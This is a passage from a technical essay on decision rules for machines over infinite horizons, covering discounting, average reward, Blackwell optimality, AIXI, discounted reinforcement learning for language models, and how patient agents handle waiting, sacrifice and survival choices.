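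A stationary policy in a process with finitely many states cannot produce losses that thin out like this. If its total is certain to fall without limit, its long-run average is negative and its expected total falls too. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the stepwise method in the processes for which designers most often use it. It can apply when a plan depends on the time or the agent's model has infinitely many states.

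In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) create a similar conflict using only rewards of 0 and 1. Their example concerns guests in an infinite hotel, but it works equally well with time steps. The steps fall into red blocks and blue blocks, with 2^(n²) steps in the nth block of each colour, and a coin is tossed until it lands heads.

- In gamble A, if the first heads comes on toss n, another coin picks a colour, and the agent earns 1 at every step in the nth block of that colour.
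- In gamble B, if the first heads comes on toss n + 1, the agent earns 1 at every step in the nth blocks of both colours. If heads comes on the first toss, it earns nothing.

Each step in the nth block has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of a reward in either gamble, so the stepwise method ranks the gambles equally. But A always yields more: 2 versus 0 if heads comes on the first toss, 16 versus 4 on the second, and 512 versus 32 on the third.

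Hong and Russell generalise this to a theorem. Applied to time steps, it states that four principles are inconsistent:

- A gamble that gives every step prospects at least as good as another gamble does is at least as good overall.
- A gamble that turns out better whatever happens is better.
- Large enough rewards at finitely many steps can outweigh any given rewards at finitely many other steps.
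- For any reward that depends on one event, some reward at the same step that depends on an equally likely or likelier event is at least as good.

Finite anonymity and Strong Pareto together imply the third principle, and the fourth is very hard to deny. So an agent that treats all steps equally has to give up either stepwise reasoning or the principle that a gamble is better if it always turns out better. Hong and Russell consider giving up that principle hopeless, because they think a theory that gets the easy cases wrong is no longer about achieving good outcomes.

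Discounting avoids the conflict by violating the third principle, since bounded rewards that come late enough can't outweigh a small reward now. The agent gets the same expected total whether it first averages over outcomes or adds over time. At δ = 0.99, the project in the table is worth about 102 either way. Outcomes with n of 6 or more have positive discounted totals, and their combined chance is 1 in 32. The agent is consistent when it accepts the project, but only because it gives so little weight to the endless losses.

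### Averaging the differences

Wilkinson's alternative, "expectations of differences", adds over time first. The agent picks one possible outcome as a baseline, adds up how far each outcome is above or below it, and then averages those sums.

Suppose an agent can have (1,1,1,...) for certain or an even chance of (2,2,2,1,1,...) and (0,0,1,1,...). If the baseline is (0,0,1,1,...), the certain stream is 2 ahead. The gamble is equally likely to be 5 ahead or level, so it averages 2.5 ahead and is better. For the energy project, let the baseline be (0,0,0,...). Every outcome of the project is infinitely far below the baseline, so the project averages −∞. Declining scores 0, so the agent declines.

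Wilkinson derives this method from three axioms:

- Stochastic dominance: if one gamble has at least as high a chance as another of producing something at least as good as any given stream, it is at least as good. This applies when the agent can rank all the possible outcomes.
- Finite expectations: gambles with finite expected totals rank by those totals.
- Separability: adding the same stream to every outcome of two gambles does not change their ranking.

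Only the second axiom requires the agent to be neutral about risk.

The method needs an extension when the differences are infinite in both directions, as when an agent chooses between (1,0,1,0,...) for certain and an even chance of (3,3,3,...) or (0,0,0,...). Wilkinson compares the gaps between neighbouring outcomes. The gap from the worst stream to the middle one is (1,0,1,0,...), and the gap from the middle one to the best is (2,3,2,3,...), which is more than twice as large. The gamble is better because it lowers the probability of gaining the smaller gap from 1 to 1/2 but raises the probability of gaining the larger one from 0 to 1/2.

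To justify the extension, Wilkinson replaces the axiom of finite expectations with two others. The first is the independence condition that Hausner used for gambles. Under the second, a gamble that yields a good stream with probability p and (0,0,0,...) otherwise is exactly as good as a guarantee of the same stream with every reward multiplied by p. His proof uses a lemma that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

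The extended method cannot rank the options when the agent cannot compare the gaps. Suppose a gamble offers a 49% chance of (2,2,2,...) and a 51% chance of (0,0,0,...). The gamble is better than (1,0,1,0,...) if the upper gap, (1,2,1,2,...), is at least 51/49 times the lower gap, (1,0,1,0,...). The upper gap is slightly too small at odd steps and more than large enough at even steps. If the agent may not use the order of the steps, it cannot determine which difference matters more. Under overtaking, the agent can rank the gamble higher, because the gains at even steps put the gamble's expected running total ahead from step 2 onwards.

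Endless randomness is a bigger obstacle for a machine. Wilkinson averages over streams that each have a positive probability. When recharging can fail at every attempt, each endless stream has probability zero, so there is nothing to average. Overtaking also fails to rank most pairs of such streams, for the same reason it fails to rank streams of coin tosses. The stepwise method handles these policies without difficulty.

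A designer might therefore add to the stepwise method a veto on any option that is certain to turn out worse than another, but the combined rule can rank options in a cycle. Let Q be an even chance of (2,2,2,...) or (−1,−1,−1,...), so that its expected rewards are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...). The stepwise method ranks the energy project above Q and Q above (0,0,0,...). The veto applies to neither comparison, because Q may turn out better or worse than either alternative. But the veto ranks (0,0,0,...) above the project, so a trader can repeatedly charge the agent to swap each option for the one ranked above it.

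### The St Petersburg gamble

Expected value can also be infinite when every prize is finite and the agent receives it at once. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite.

Russell and Isaacs argue in *Infinite Prospects* (2020) that a ticket for this gamble has no fair price. If the gamble paid nothing after toss k, it would be worth k. The full gamble is better than this truncated version for every k, so the ticket is worth more than any finite amount. But the prize is certain to be finite, so anything worth more than every finite amount is better than the ticket. No hyperreal or surreal price can be fair either, because any price above all finite amounts is also above every possible prize.

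Ord nevertheless assigns the ticket an infinite value, which depends on the order of addition. If we add the contributions toss by toss, the sum after T tosses is T, and the hyperreal total is ω. Ord prefers to add them by utility level, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Only levels 2, 4, 8, 16, ... contribute, so the sum after T levels is log₂T, rounded down (19 after a million levels), and the total is log₂ω, rounded down.

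Time gives a robot's rewards a natural order, but it does not order the ticket's possible prizes, because only one of them will ever arrive. The order we choose still affects how the ticket ranks against the stream (1,1,1,...), which is worth ω. If we add up the ticket's value toss by toss, the ticket is as good as that stream and better than a 50% chance of it. If we add by utility level, any real chance of the stream, however small, is better than the ticket.

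Adding by levels also has the awkward result that doubling every prize doesn't double the total. The smallest prize moves from level 2 to level 4, and the new total is 2 less than twice the original. Ord suggests adding over probability instead, from the worst prizes to the best, so that doubling the prizes would double the value.

When some prizes are negative, the order in which we add the terms can determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Meacham mentions the Pasadena game, in which the contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order they add up to about 0.69. If we take nine negative terms after each positive one, the same terms add up to about −0.41. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution that is at least as hard to evaluate.

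Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that prizes and their probabilities cannot determine the value of such gambles if the value of a combination must equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, let X be the prize from a St Petersburg gamble, and suppose we toss one more coin. Ticket Y pays 2 on heads and 2X on tails, and ticket Z pays 2X on heads and 2 on tails. Both tickets offer the same prizes as X with the same probabilities, yet Y and Z together always pay 2 more than two copies of X. If X, Y and Z had the same value and their values added, that extra 2 would be worth nothing.

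Giving the ticket an infinite value also violates the dominance principle that a sure thing better than every possible prize of a gamble is worth more than the gamble. Suppose a stream has utility 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and 0 at all others. Its hyperreal total is log₂ω rounded down, which is also Ord's value for the ticket. An agent that uses Ord's values would therefore swap the stream for the ticket plus a small bonus. It would certainly regret the swap, because the stream's total eventually passes any finite prize. Ord considers ruling out such small infinite values for sure outcomes, but streams like this one naturally have them. His best guess is that we have to abandon the principle in infinite cases.

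Taking expectations of differences preserves this principle. Every possible prize is infinitely worse than the stream, so the stream is better than the ticket, and the ticket is still better than any fixed finite prize. The agent ranks these options correctly, although it has no number for the ticket's value.

A stronger principle, which Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, fails even for an agent that assigns no infinite numbers. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or endless list of cases, each with some probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall. Two independent St Petersburg tickets, A and B, create a problem for this principle. An agent that knows A's prize will prefer B, whatever that prize is, because it is finite. Likewise, an agent that knows B's prize will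 prefer A. By the principle, each ticket would have to be better than the other.

This leads to sure losses. Suppose the agent holds A and can exchange it for B plus 100, but has to spend 50 on travel. The trip looks worthwhile, but on arrival the agent learns that B's prize is 16. It values A at more than 116, so it keeps A and has wasted 50. It would have lost the 50 whatever B's prize was. An agent that foresees its change of mind can avoid this trip. But Russell and Isaacs describe a similar case in which such an agent pays 50 to avoid learning a ticket's prize, although it could have heard the prize and kept the ticket for free.

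An agent that commits to the exchange in advance does not waste the fare. Russell and Isaacs object that such an agent uses decision theory only to choose its plan. Commitment also requires it to trade a ticket that it values above every finite amount for 116. To avoid the problem without commitment, an agent needs preferences under which no endless series of prizes keeps doubling in value.

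## Which rules a machine can compute and learn

A machine that can rank any two policies still has to find the best one. A robot with 20 states and 3 actions in each has 3²⁰ stationary policies, about 3.5 billion, which is too many to compare one at a time. Planning algorithms start from a rough estimate or a poor policy and improve it step by step. Whether these steps reach the best policy depends on the rule for comparing utility streams.

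### A fixed discount factor

Under discounting, the machine can use value iteration, which updates its guess at each state's value from its guess for the next state. Suppose the battery robot earns 2 for each step of service. If C is its value when charged and E its value when empty, then C = 2 + δE and E = δC, so at δ = 0.9 the true values are 10.53 and 9.47. If both guesses start at 0, the updates give 2 and 0, then 2 and 1.8, then 3.62 and 1.8. The larger of the two errors falls from 10.53 to 9.47, then 8.53, then 7.67, shrinking by a tenth with each update.

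The errors shrink like this in every finite process:

1. Take two sets of guesses that differ by at most d in every state. For any given action, the next reward is the same under both, and the average guess for the next state differs by at most d. Multiplying by δ leaves a difference of at most δd in the action's estimated value.
2. The update keeps only the value of the best action. If no action's value differs by more than δd, the highest values can't differ by more than δd either.
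3. Now let one of the two sets be the true values, which an update leaves unchanged. Each update then multiplies the largest error in the other set by δ or less.

The machine can also use the size of an update to determine when to stop. If an update changes no guess by more than e, every new guess is within δe/(1 − δ) of its true value. At δ = 0.99, if no guess changes by more than 0.001, the error is at most 0.099.

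A machine that doesn't know the process can learn from samples instead. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus δ times its highest estimate for the next state. The estimates converge if the machine keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate.

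Policy iteration finds an exact answer. It solves the equations for the current policy's values, switches to any action that looks better by those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) note in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* that for any fixed δ, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, however many digits the rewards have. They also cite a proof that the work can grow exponentially with the number of states if δ can be arbitrarily close to 1.

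### Average reward

With δ = 1, the first step of the convergence argument shows only that two sets of guesses don't move further apart. The battery robot's guesses are then 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, ... for the charged state and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, ... for the empty state. Both sequences grow without bound. Their difference should settle at 1, the difference between the two states' biases, but it alternates between 2 and 0.

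The robot's regular cycle causes this, and averaging each new guess with the old one fixes it. The difference is then 1 from the first update on. After that, both guesses rise by 1/2 per update, which is half the true gain because each update now counts for half a step.

A harder problem arises when a process has several regions that the machine can't leave, each with its own average reward. No single number then describes a policy's long-run performance. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) observe in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that nearly all recent algorithms for average reward exclude such cases by assumption. One common assumption, the unichain condition, is that under each policy the machine ends up in the same recurring set of states wherever it starts. Checking whether a process meets this condition is NP-hard even when the process is fully known, so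 no known method does it quickly in every case. Linear programming can find a policy with the best average reward even when the condition fails, but it needs a complete description of the process.

The average can also jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose a robot gets no reward in one room and a reward of 1 per step in the next, which it never leaves. Its long-run average is 1 if it goes through the door with probability 0.001 at each step, but 0 if that probability is 0. Every positive probability gives the same average, so a learner that adjusts its policy gradually gets no reward for leaving sooner. The discounted value at δ = 0.99 rises smoothly with the probability, from 0 at probability 0 to about 9 at 0.001 and 99 at 1.

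To take account of finite gains and losses, the machine must also optimise bias. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, credit Veinott with doing this by policy improvement and Denardo by linear programming. Either method is enough for a designer who accepts limit-discounted utilitarianism. Under overtaking, an algorithm may have no optimal policy to find, as happens with the robot when its small job yields between 0 and 2.

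### How close to 1 is close enough?

A designer who wants a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal for every δ close enough to 1, could choose a high δ and run an ordinary discounting algorithm. As we saw in the three-state process, the discounted value of serving at once exceeds that of doing the small job for c by 2/(1 + δ) − c, so serving at once is better while δ is below 2/c − 1. The small job is better only above δ = 0.980 if c is 1.01, and only above δ = 0.998 if c is 1.001.

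No single δ is safe for all problems, because for any δ the designer picks, some c slightly above 1 has a higher threshold. At c = 1, serving at once is best for every δ, and the threshold drops to 0. A tiny error in measuring c can therefore move the threshold from 0 almost to 1. This robot loses little from the mistake, an average lead of only c − 1. In other processes, the wrong δ can lead to a lower average reward, and then the loss recurs at every step.

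Grand-Clément and Petrik define the threshold as the smallest discount factor above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. They prove that every finite process has one, and warn against a similar definition that doesn't work. Suppose a machine chooses once among three streams, all of which end in zeros:

- (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), worth 1
- (0, 6, −8, 0, ...), worth 6δ − 8δ²
- (0, 8/3, −16/9, 0, ...), worth (8/3)δ − (16/9)δ²

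The stream that starts with 1 is optimal for every δ from 1/2 up, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. But at δ = 3/4 the stream with 8/3 is also worth exactly 1, so an algorithm run at that δ might return it. The safe threshold is therefore 3/4. A designer can't rely on raising δ until the answer stops changing, because for any finite list of discount factors, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a process in which the ranking of two policies reverses at each one.

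They also give a formula for a safe δ. The difference between two policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in δ, and the policies' ranking can change only where the numerator is zero. For the robot with c = 1.01, the numerator multiplied by 100 is 99 − 101δ, which is zero at δ = 99/101. If a polynomial has whole-number coefficients of limited size, its distinct roots can't be arbitrarily close together. In the general construction, 1 is a root, so the last change in ranking must happen at least a calculable distance below 1.

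That distance is too conservative to be useful. For this robot, the formula gives a safe δ of about 1 − 10⁻⁸⁸, although 0.981 would be enough. Linear programming can in principle handle such a number in polynomial time, because writing it down takes only about 88 digits, but value iteration would need roughly 10⁸⁸ updates to converge. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) have since tightened the bounds in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*.

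Some thresholds are extremely close to 1. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan construct processes whose thresholds get exponentially closer to 1 as the number of states grows. They also find such thresholds in a simplified model of medical treatment. A patient moves between stages of illness, the last of which is death. At each step a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose, with rewards of 10, 8 and 6 respectively. Stronger doses earn less because they are more invasive. On the high dose, the patient is typically five times as likely to improve by a stage as to get worse, so each extra stage multiplies expected survival by about five. The effective horizon at the threshold grows at the same rate. The threshold is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ with 15 states, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ with 25 and 1 − 10⁻²⁷ with 40.

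Standard software can't work with such numbers, because a 64-bit floating-point number can't distinguish even 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1. On a process with only two states, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan found that value iteration took 13 seconds at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁵ and half an hour at 1 − 10⁻⁷. Linear programming gave wrong results from 1 − 10⁻⁸ on, and policy iteration failed at 1 − 10⁻¹⁷. This limitation matters little in the medical case, because no patient lives for 10¹⁷ steps and a doctor has no use for a policy that is best only over such a horizon.

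A threshold may not exist if the designer knows the transition probabilities only roughly and plans for the worst case. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that one still exists if the set of possible probabilities for each action has finitely many corners, as when each probability has an upper and a lower limit. For a different kind of set, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, construct two actions whose worst-case values cross infinitely often as δ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

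### Treating the discount factor as a symbol

Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan avoid choosing a number for δ. Their algorithms treat it as a symbol and compare policies by the formulas for their values. For the robot, serving at once leads by

(2 − c − cδ)/(1 + δ)

To find the sign of this lead for all δ close to 1, the machine puts δ = 1 into the formula. If c is 1.01, the result is −0.02/2 = −0.01, so the job wins. If c is 1, the numerator becomes 1 − δ, which is 0 at δ = 1, so the machine divides out 1 − δ. This factor is positive for every δ below 1, so removing it doesn't change the sign. The remaining expression, 1/(1 + δ), is 1/2 at δ = 1, so serving at once wins.

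With this comparison, policy iteration makes the same switches as it would at a numerical δ extremely close to 1, but without rounding errors. For processes without randomness, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan obtain the first algorithms that find a Blackwell-optimal policy in a number of operations polynomial in the number of states and actions alone. For processes with randomness, their bound is between polynomial and exponential. Their unoptimised program solved problems without randomness of up to 100 states in about three minutes on a desktop computer. Problems with randomness could take more than an hour with only 20 states, because the formulas become very long.

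This method is also a workable substitute for hyperreal values. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, had already used ratios of polynomials as a number system with infinite and infinitely small members. The stream (1,1,1,...) has the value 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds any given real number once δ is close enough to 1, so it can stand in for ω. The value of (0,1,1,...) is exactly 1 less. In the original example, the robot with the charged battery leads the one with the empty battery by 1/(1 + δ), which is infinitesimally more than 1/2, and we don't need an ultrafilter to determine whether ω is odd. If the machine rounds finite differences to the nearest real number, its verdicts match those of limit-discounted utilitarianism. The number system can't represent the values of some streams, such as the one that has rewards only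 at square-numbered steps, but no stationary policy in a finite process produces those streams.

### Learning when two policies tie

These algorithms need exact rewards and probabilities, but a learner has only estimates. Boone and Tuynman show how much this matters with an example that has one unknown number, θ, which is near 0. Staying in place 1 gives a machine an average reward of 2 per step, and staying in place 2 gives 2 + θ. Moving from place 2 to place 1 gives 3, and moving back gives 0. The individual rewards are noisy.

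If θ is negative, the machine should settle in place 1, and if θ is positive, in place 2. If θ is 0, both places have the same gain, but settling in place 1 has the higher bias, by 2 if the machine starts in place 1 and by 1 if it starts in place 2.

Suppose θ is 0 and the learner chooses the best policy for its current estimates. In Boone and Tuynman's illustration, two averages that are both truly 2 are estimated as 2.1 and 1.96. However long the learner continues, its estimate for place 2 is too high about half the time, and it picks the wrong policy whenever that estimate is higher than the one for place 1.

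Their algorithm instead treats nearly equal gains as tied and compares the biases. After t steps, its tolerance is t^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the noise. After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1, while the estimated payments in this example are typically off by about 0.02. The algorithm therefore comes to distinguish true ties from real differences, and its probability of recommending a wrong policy approaches zero. The same method works for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, but it can be very slow. If θ is really 0.001, the tolerance stays above θ for the first trillion steps.

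The learner also can't always know when it has found the answer. It can stop with a guarantee only if the process has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other action looks better when judged by the policy's own gain and bias. At θ = 0, settling in either place passes this test, so the learner can't stop with a guarantee there. When only one policy passes, the learner can stop once that policy is the only Bellman-optimal one in every process that fits its data.

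Aiming only for the highest gain doesn't help, because the condition for stopping is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality. At θ = 0, both policies have the highest gain, but the learner can't certify either. It could still establish that each policy's gain is within, say, 0.01 of the best. Boone and Tuynman suggest this kind of near-optimality as a way forward, and it would be good enough for most machines.

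They also assume that the machine can get from any state to any other, so that it can explore everywhere without becoming trapped. This assumption is harder to accept. Even the three-state robot violates it, since it never returns to its starting state unless someone resets it. Their algorithm also explores by choosing actions at random. If one of ten actions in some state destroys the machine, it has only about a 1% chance of surviving 44 visits to that state. The guarantees therefore suit a simulator, or a machine whose errors people can undo, but don't cover a machine that could do permanent harm while it learns.

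### Agents that consider every computable world

AIXI, an idealised general-purpose agent, considers every world that a program can simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It matters here as a limiting case, since *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI of this kind as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

AIXI bases its choices on its whole history, which keeps growing, so it can't assume that it will ever return to the same state. Some of its possible worlds have no long-run average reward, and there may be no threshold discount factor. Its designers therefore weight the reward at each step, using weights that have a finite sum. If the weight at step t is 1/(t(t + 1)), for example, the weights add up to 1, and those after step 999 add up to 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 999 can change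 the agent's total by at most 0.001, whichever world it is in. Without such weights, the possibility of endless reward would again make the expected total infinite.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the weighted sum with a more general utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. They prove that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous, meaning that once two histories have agreed for long enough, their utilities must be close, whatever happens afterwards. A sum of bounded rewards meets this condition when its weights have a finite total.

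In their example, a button pays 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Without discounting, pressing one step later is always better and never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. The utility function isn't continuous, because after any number of steps without a press, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

Goals that depend only on the infinite tail of a history fail the condition in the same way. If an agent's goal is only to succeed infinitely often, or to have a high long-run average, no finite beginning of the history narrows down the result. Wyeth and Hutter point out that optimal policies for such goals often don't exist. A designer therefore can't give an agent such a goal in every computable world and expect an optimal policy to exist, although one always exists for average reward when a robot has finitely many states.

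Even when an optimal policy exists, a program may be unable to find it. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions, and because of the halting problem the agent can't exclude them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways to handle the missing predictions. The agent can treat the end of the predictions as its own death, or it can treat what comes next as completely unknown and assume the worst possible continuation.

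How an agent treats the end of an interaction can reverse its decision. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the agent treats the end as death, with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But if it assumes the worst continuation and every possible reward is 1 or 2, it counts a reward of 1 for each step after the end, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. Adding 0 to the possible rewards removes the disagreement, because the worst continuation then gives 0, as death does.

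Assuming the worst makes the values somewhat easier to compute. If a program can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Even when the approximation works, the program can't determine how far its estimates are below the true values, so it can't reliably identify the better of two policies. An earlier result by Leike and Hutter, which Wyeth and Hutter cite, shows that a program can eventually settle on nearly optimal choices for AIXI, though it can't detect when it has done so.

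### How developers train language models

Developers of language models mostly avoid the problem of infinite streams. Wyeth and Hutter note that the main method of pre-training is next-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Each prediction is scored separately, with no sum of future rewards. Reinforcement learning comes later, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* describes a set-up in which every task has a finite horizon. The model writes until it stops or reaches a limit of between 786 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the task, then earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected undiscounted total is the probability of success, so a discount factor of 1 causes no difficulty.

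The study uses a discount to shorten the answers, and as we saw, too low a factor can favour speed over accuracy. Even 0.9999 per token may be too low. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and always uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 85% of the time and uses 200. With a factor of 0.9999, the short answers score 0.833 and the long ones 0.814. The more accurate policy wins only above about 0.99993. For any finite set of questions and policies, some factor below 1 is close enough to 1 for all of them, but the developer has to find it by trial. The study recommends lowering the factor until accuracy on the training questions begins to drop.

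They discount the reward for correctness according to the number of reasoning tokens, but don't discount the reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the models sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. The table gives some of the results from discounting only the reasoning tokens.

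| Model | Test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH (harder problems) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 (competition) | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
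| Phi-4 | Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, usually with little change in accuracy except for a jump on AMC 2023, which has a small set of questions. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about the best discount for a large model.

In this set-up, nothing that happens after the model submits its answer affects its reward. So if a model works through thousands of such tasks over months, this training doesn't teach it how to weigh a benefit in one task against a loss in a later one. A developer who wants it to make such trade-offs has to reward results over longer periods and choose a discount factor or another rule for comparing them.

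## Waiting, sacrifice and survival over an unbounded horizon

Overtaking, catching-up, limit-discounted utilitarianism and hyperreal totals disagree about oscillating streams, but they give the same advice when an agent can pay now for a lasting benefit, wait for a better offer or prolong its own operation. Call an agent that follows any of them patient, and suppose that it judges gambles by the expected reward at each step. It faces four choices:

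- Sacrifice: it can give up some utility at step 1 to gain 0.01 at every later step.
- Waiting: it can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and collecting at step n pays n + 1.
- Survival: it earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and a one-off payment cuts the risk of breakdown from 1 in 10,000 per step to 1 in a million.
- Double or nothing: it starts with a stake of 1 and can gamble all of it once per step, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it. It receives the stake when it stops.

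| | Discounting at δ = 0.99 | Patient agent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it gives up for the permanent gain | 0.99 | any finite amount | any finite amount |
| When it collects the growing reward | step 98 or 99 | never | indifferent |
| Most it pays for the lower risk | 0.97 | 990,000 | indifferent at any price |
| When it stops gambling | never | never | indifferent |

### Sacrifice

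Suppose the permanent gain requires an initial loss of a million. The agent breaks even at step 100,000,001 and is ahead from then on, so a patient agent accepts. An average-reward agent also accepts, because the loss disappears from the long-run average and the average rises by 0.01. A larger loss would delay the break-even point without changing either decision. The earlier discounting agent would accept a loss of at most 0.99, and even at δ = 0.9999 the limit is only about 100.

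This is Arrow's complaint about equal treatment of generations, and the problem gets worse when the offers repeat. Suppose that at every step t the agent can give up 0.01t of utility to gain 0.01 at each later step. The gains match the sacrifice after t more steps, so the patient agent accepts every offer. At step t it then receives 0.01 from each of the t − 1 earlier offers and gives up 0.01t for the new one, for a net of −0.01. It is worse off at every step than an agent that never accepts. The discounting agent does much better. It accepts the first 98 offers and is indifferent about the next. If it stops there, it receives 0.98 per step forever.

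In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) tell a similar story about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell, and repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell. The man accepts every time, for the same good reason, and spends eternity in Hell. They argue that his mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept.

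By looking ahead, the patient agent can rule out buying forever, but it can't determine when to stop. If it stops after n purchases, it ends up with 0.01n per step, so stopping after n + 1 purchases is always better.

### Waiting

The growing reward has the same structure. At δ = 0.99, waiting one more step raises the payoff from n + 1 to n + 2 but multiplies its weight by 0.99. The two effects cancel at n = 98, so the agent collects either 99 at step 98 or 100 at step 99. At δ = 0.999, it collects at step 998 or 999.

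A patient agent can always gain 1 by waiting another step, so it never collects and gets nothing, which is worse than collecting at any step. An average-reward agent ranks all the options equally, including never collecting, so its rule permits collecting the reward but doesn't favor it.

Philosophers have discussed such choices since at least 1983, when John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine that keeps improving forever and asked when we should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Arntzenius and his co-authors consider someone whom God will let live for any finite time that person names. If the value of a life has an upper limit, the person can get close to it by naming a very large number of years. If the value grows in proportion to length, they think there is no answer to what the person should choose. We can only say that asking for two years is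 better than asking for one, and so on.

The designer still needs the agent to act, and one remedy is to bind it to a plan. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and is expelled. They say that Eve should bind herself to a finite number of pieces if she can. If she can't, and her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, they hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. They attribute her expulsion to her inability to bind herself rather than to irrationality.

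In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects this defence, which rests on the claim that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* attributes the problem to a discontinuity at infinity, where the choices in a sequence get better and better but the choice they converge to is much worse. The agents it describes can be money-pumped even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

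For a machine, it matters less who is right about rationality, since a designer can write the commitment into the program, but the commitment has to be very reliable. If Eve's plan leaves an independent chance of one in ten million that she takes each later piece, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. In the waiting case, such slips help, because a robot that collects with probability 1/1,000 at each step is practically certain to collect eventually, and its expected payoff is 1,001. A smaller positive probability would give a higher expected payoff, so there is no best probability, but any positive probability is better than waiting forever.

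The other remedy is to accept a payoff that is good enough. A robot that collects as soon as the payoff reaches 100 stops at step 99, as an agent with δ = 0.99 might. Both numbers are arbitrary, but the threshold affects only this task, while the discount factor also changes how the agent treats maintenance, pollution and everything else with delayed effects. The threshold is therefore the better tool if the designer knows enough about the task to set one.

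A known 1% risk of breaking down at each step supplies a stopping point, since the calculation is the same as for δ = 0.99. If the risk is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%, as in the opening section's example, the expected payoff is highest, at 100.1, for a plan to collect around step 900, but it is still 100.0 for a plan to collect at step one million. The agent then has a best plan, but loses almost nothing by planning to wait a thousand times longer.

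### Survival

In the survival case, the sacrifice raises the robot's expected lifetime from 10,000 steps to a million. Both expected totals are finite, so the patient agent compares them and will give up anything up to 990,000, which is 99 times the total it would otherwise expect. At δ = 0.99 the two futures are worth 99.02 and 99.99, so the discounting agent will give up at most 0.97. This limit rises steeply with δ, to about 4,900 at 0.9999 and 490,000 at 0.999999.

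The average-reward agent is indifferent even to a free repair, because the robot eventually breaks down with or without it and the long-run average is 0 in both cases. If the repair removed the risk of breakdown entirely, the average would rise to 1, and the agent would pay any finite price for it.

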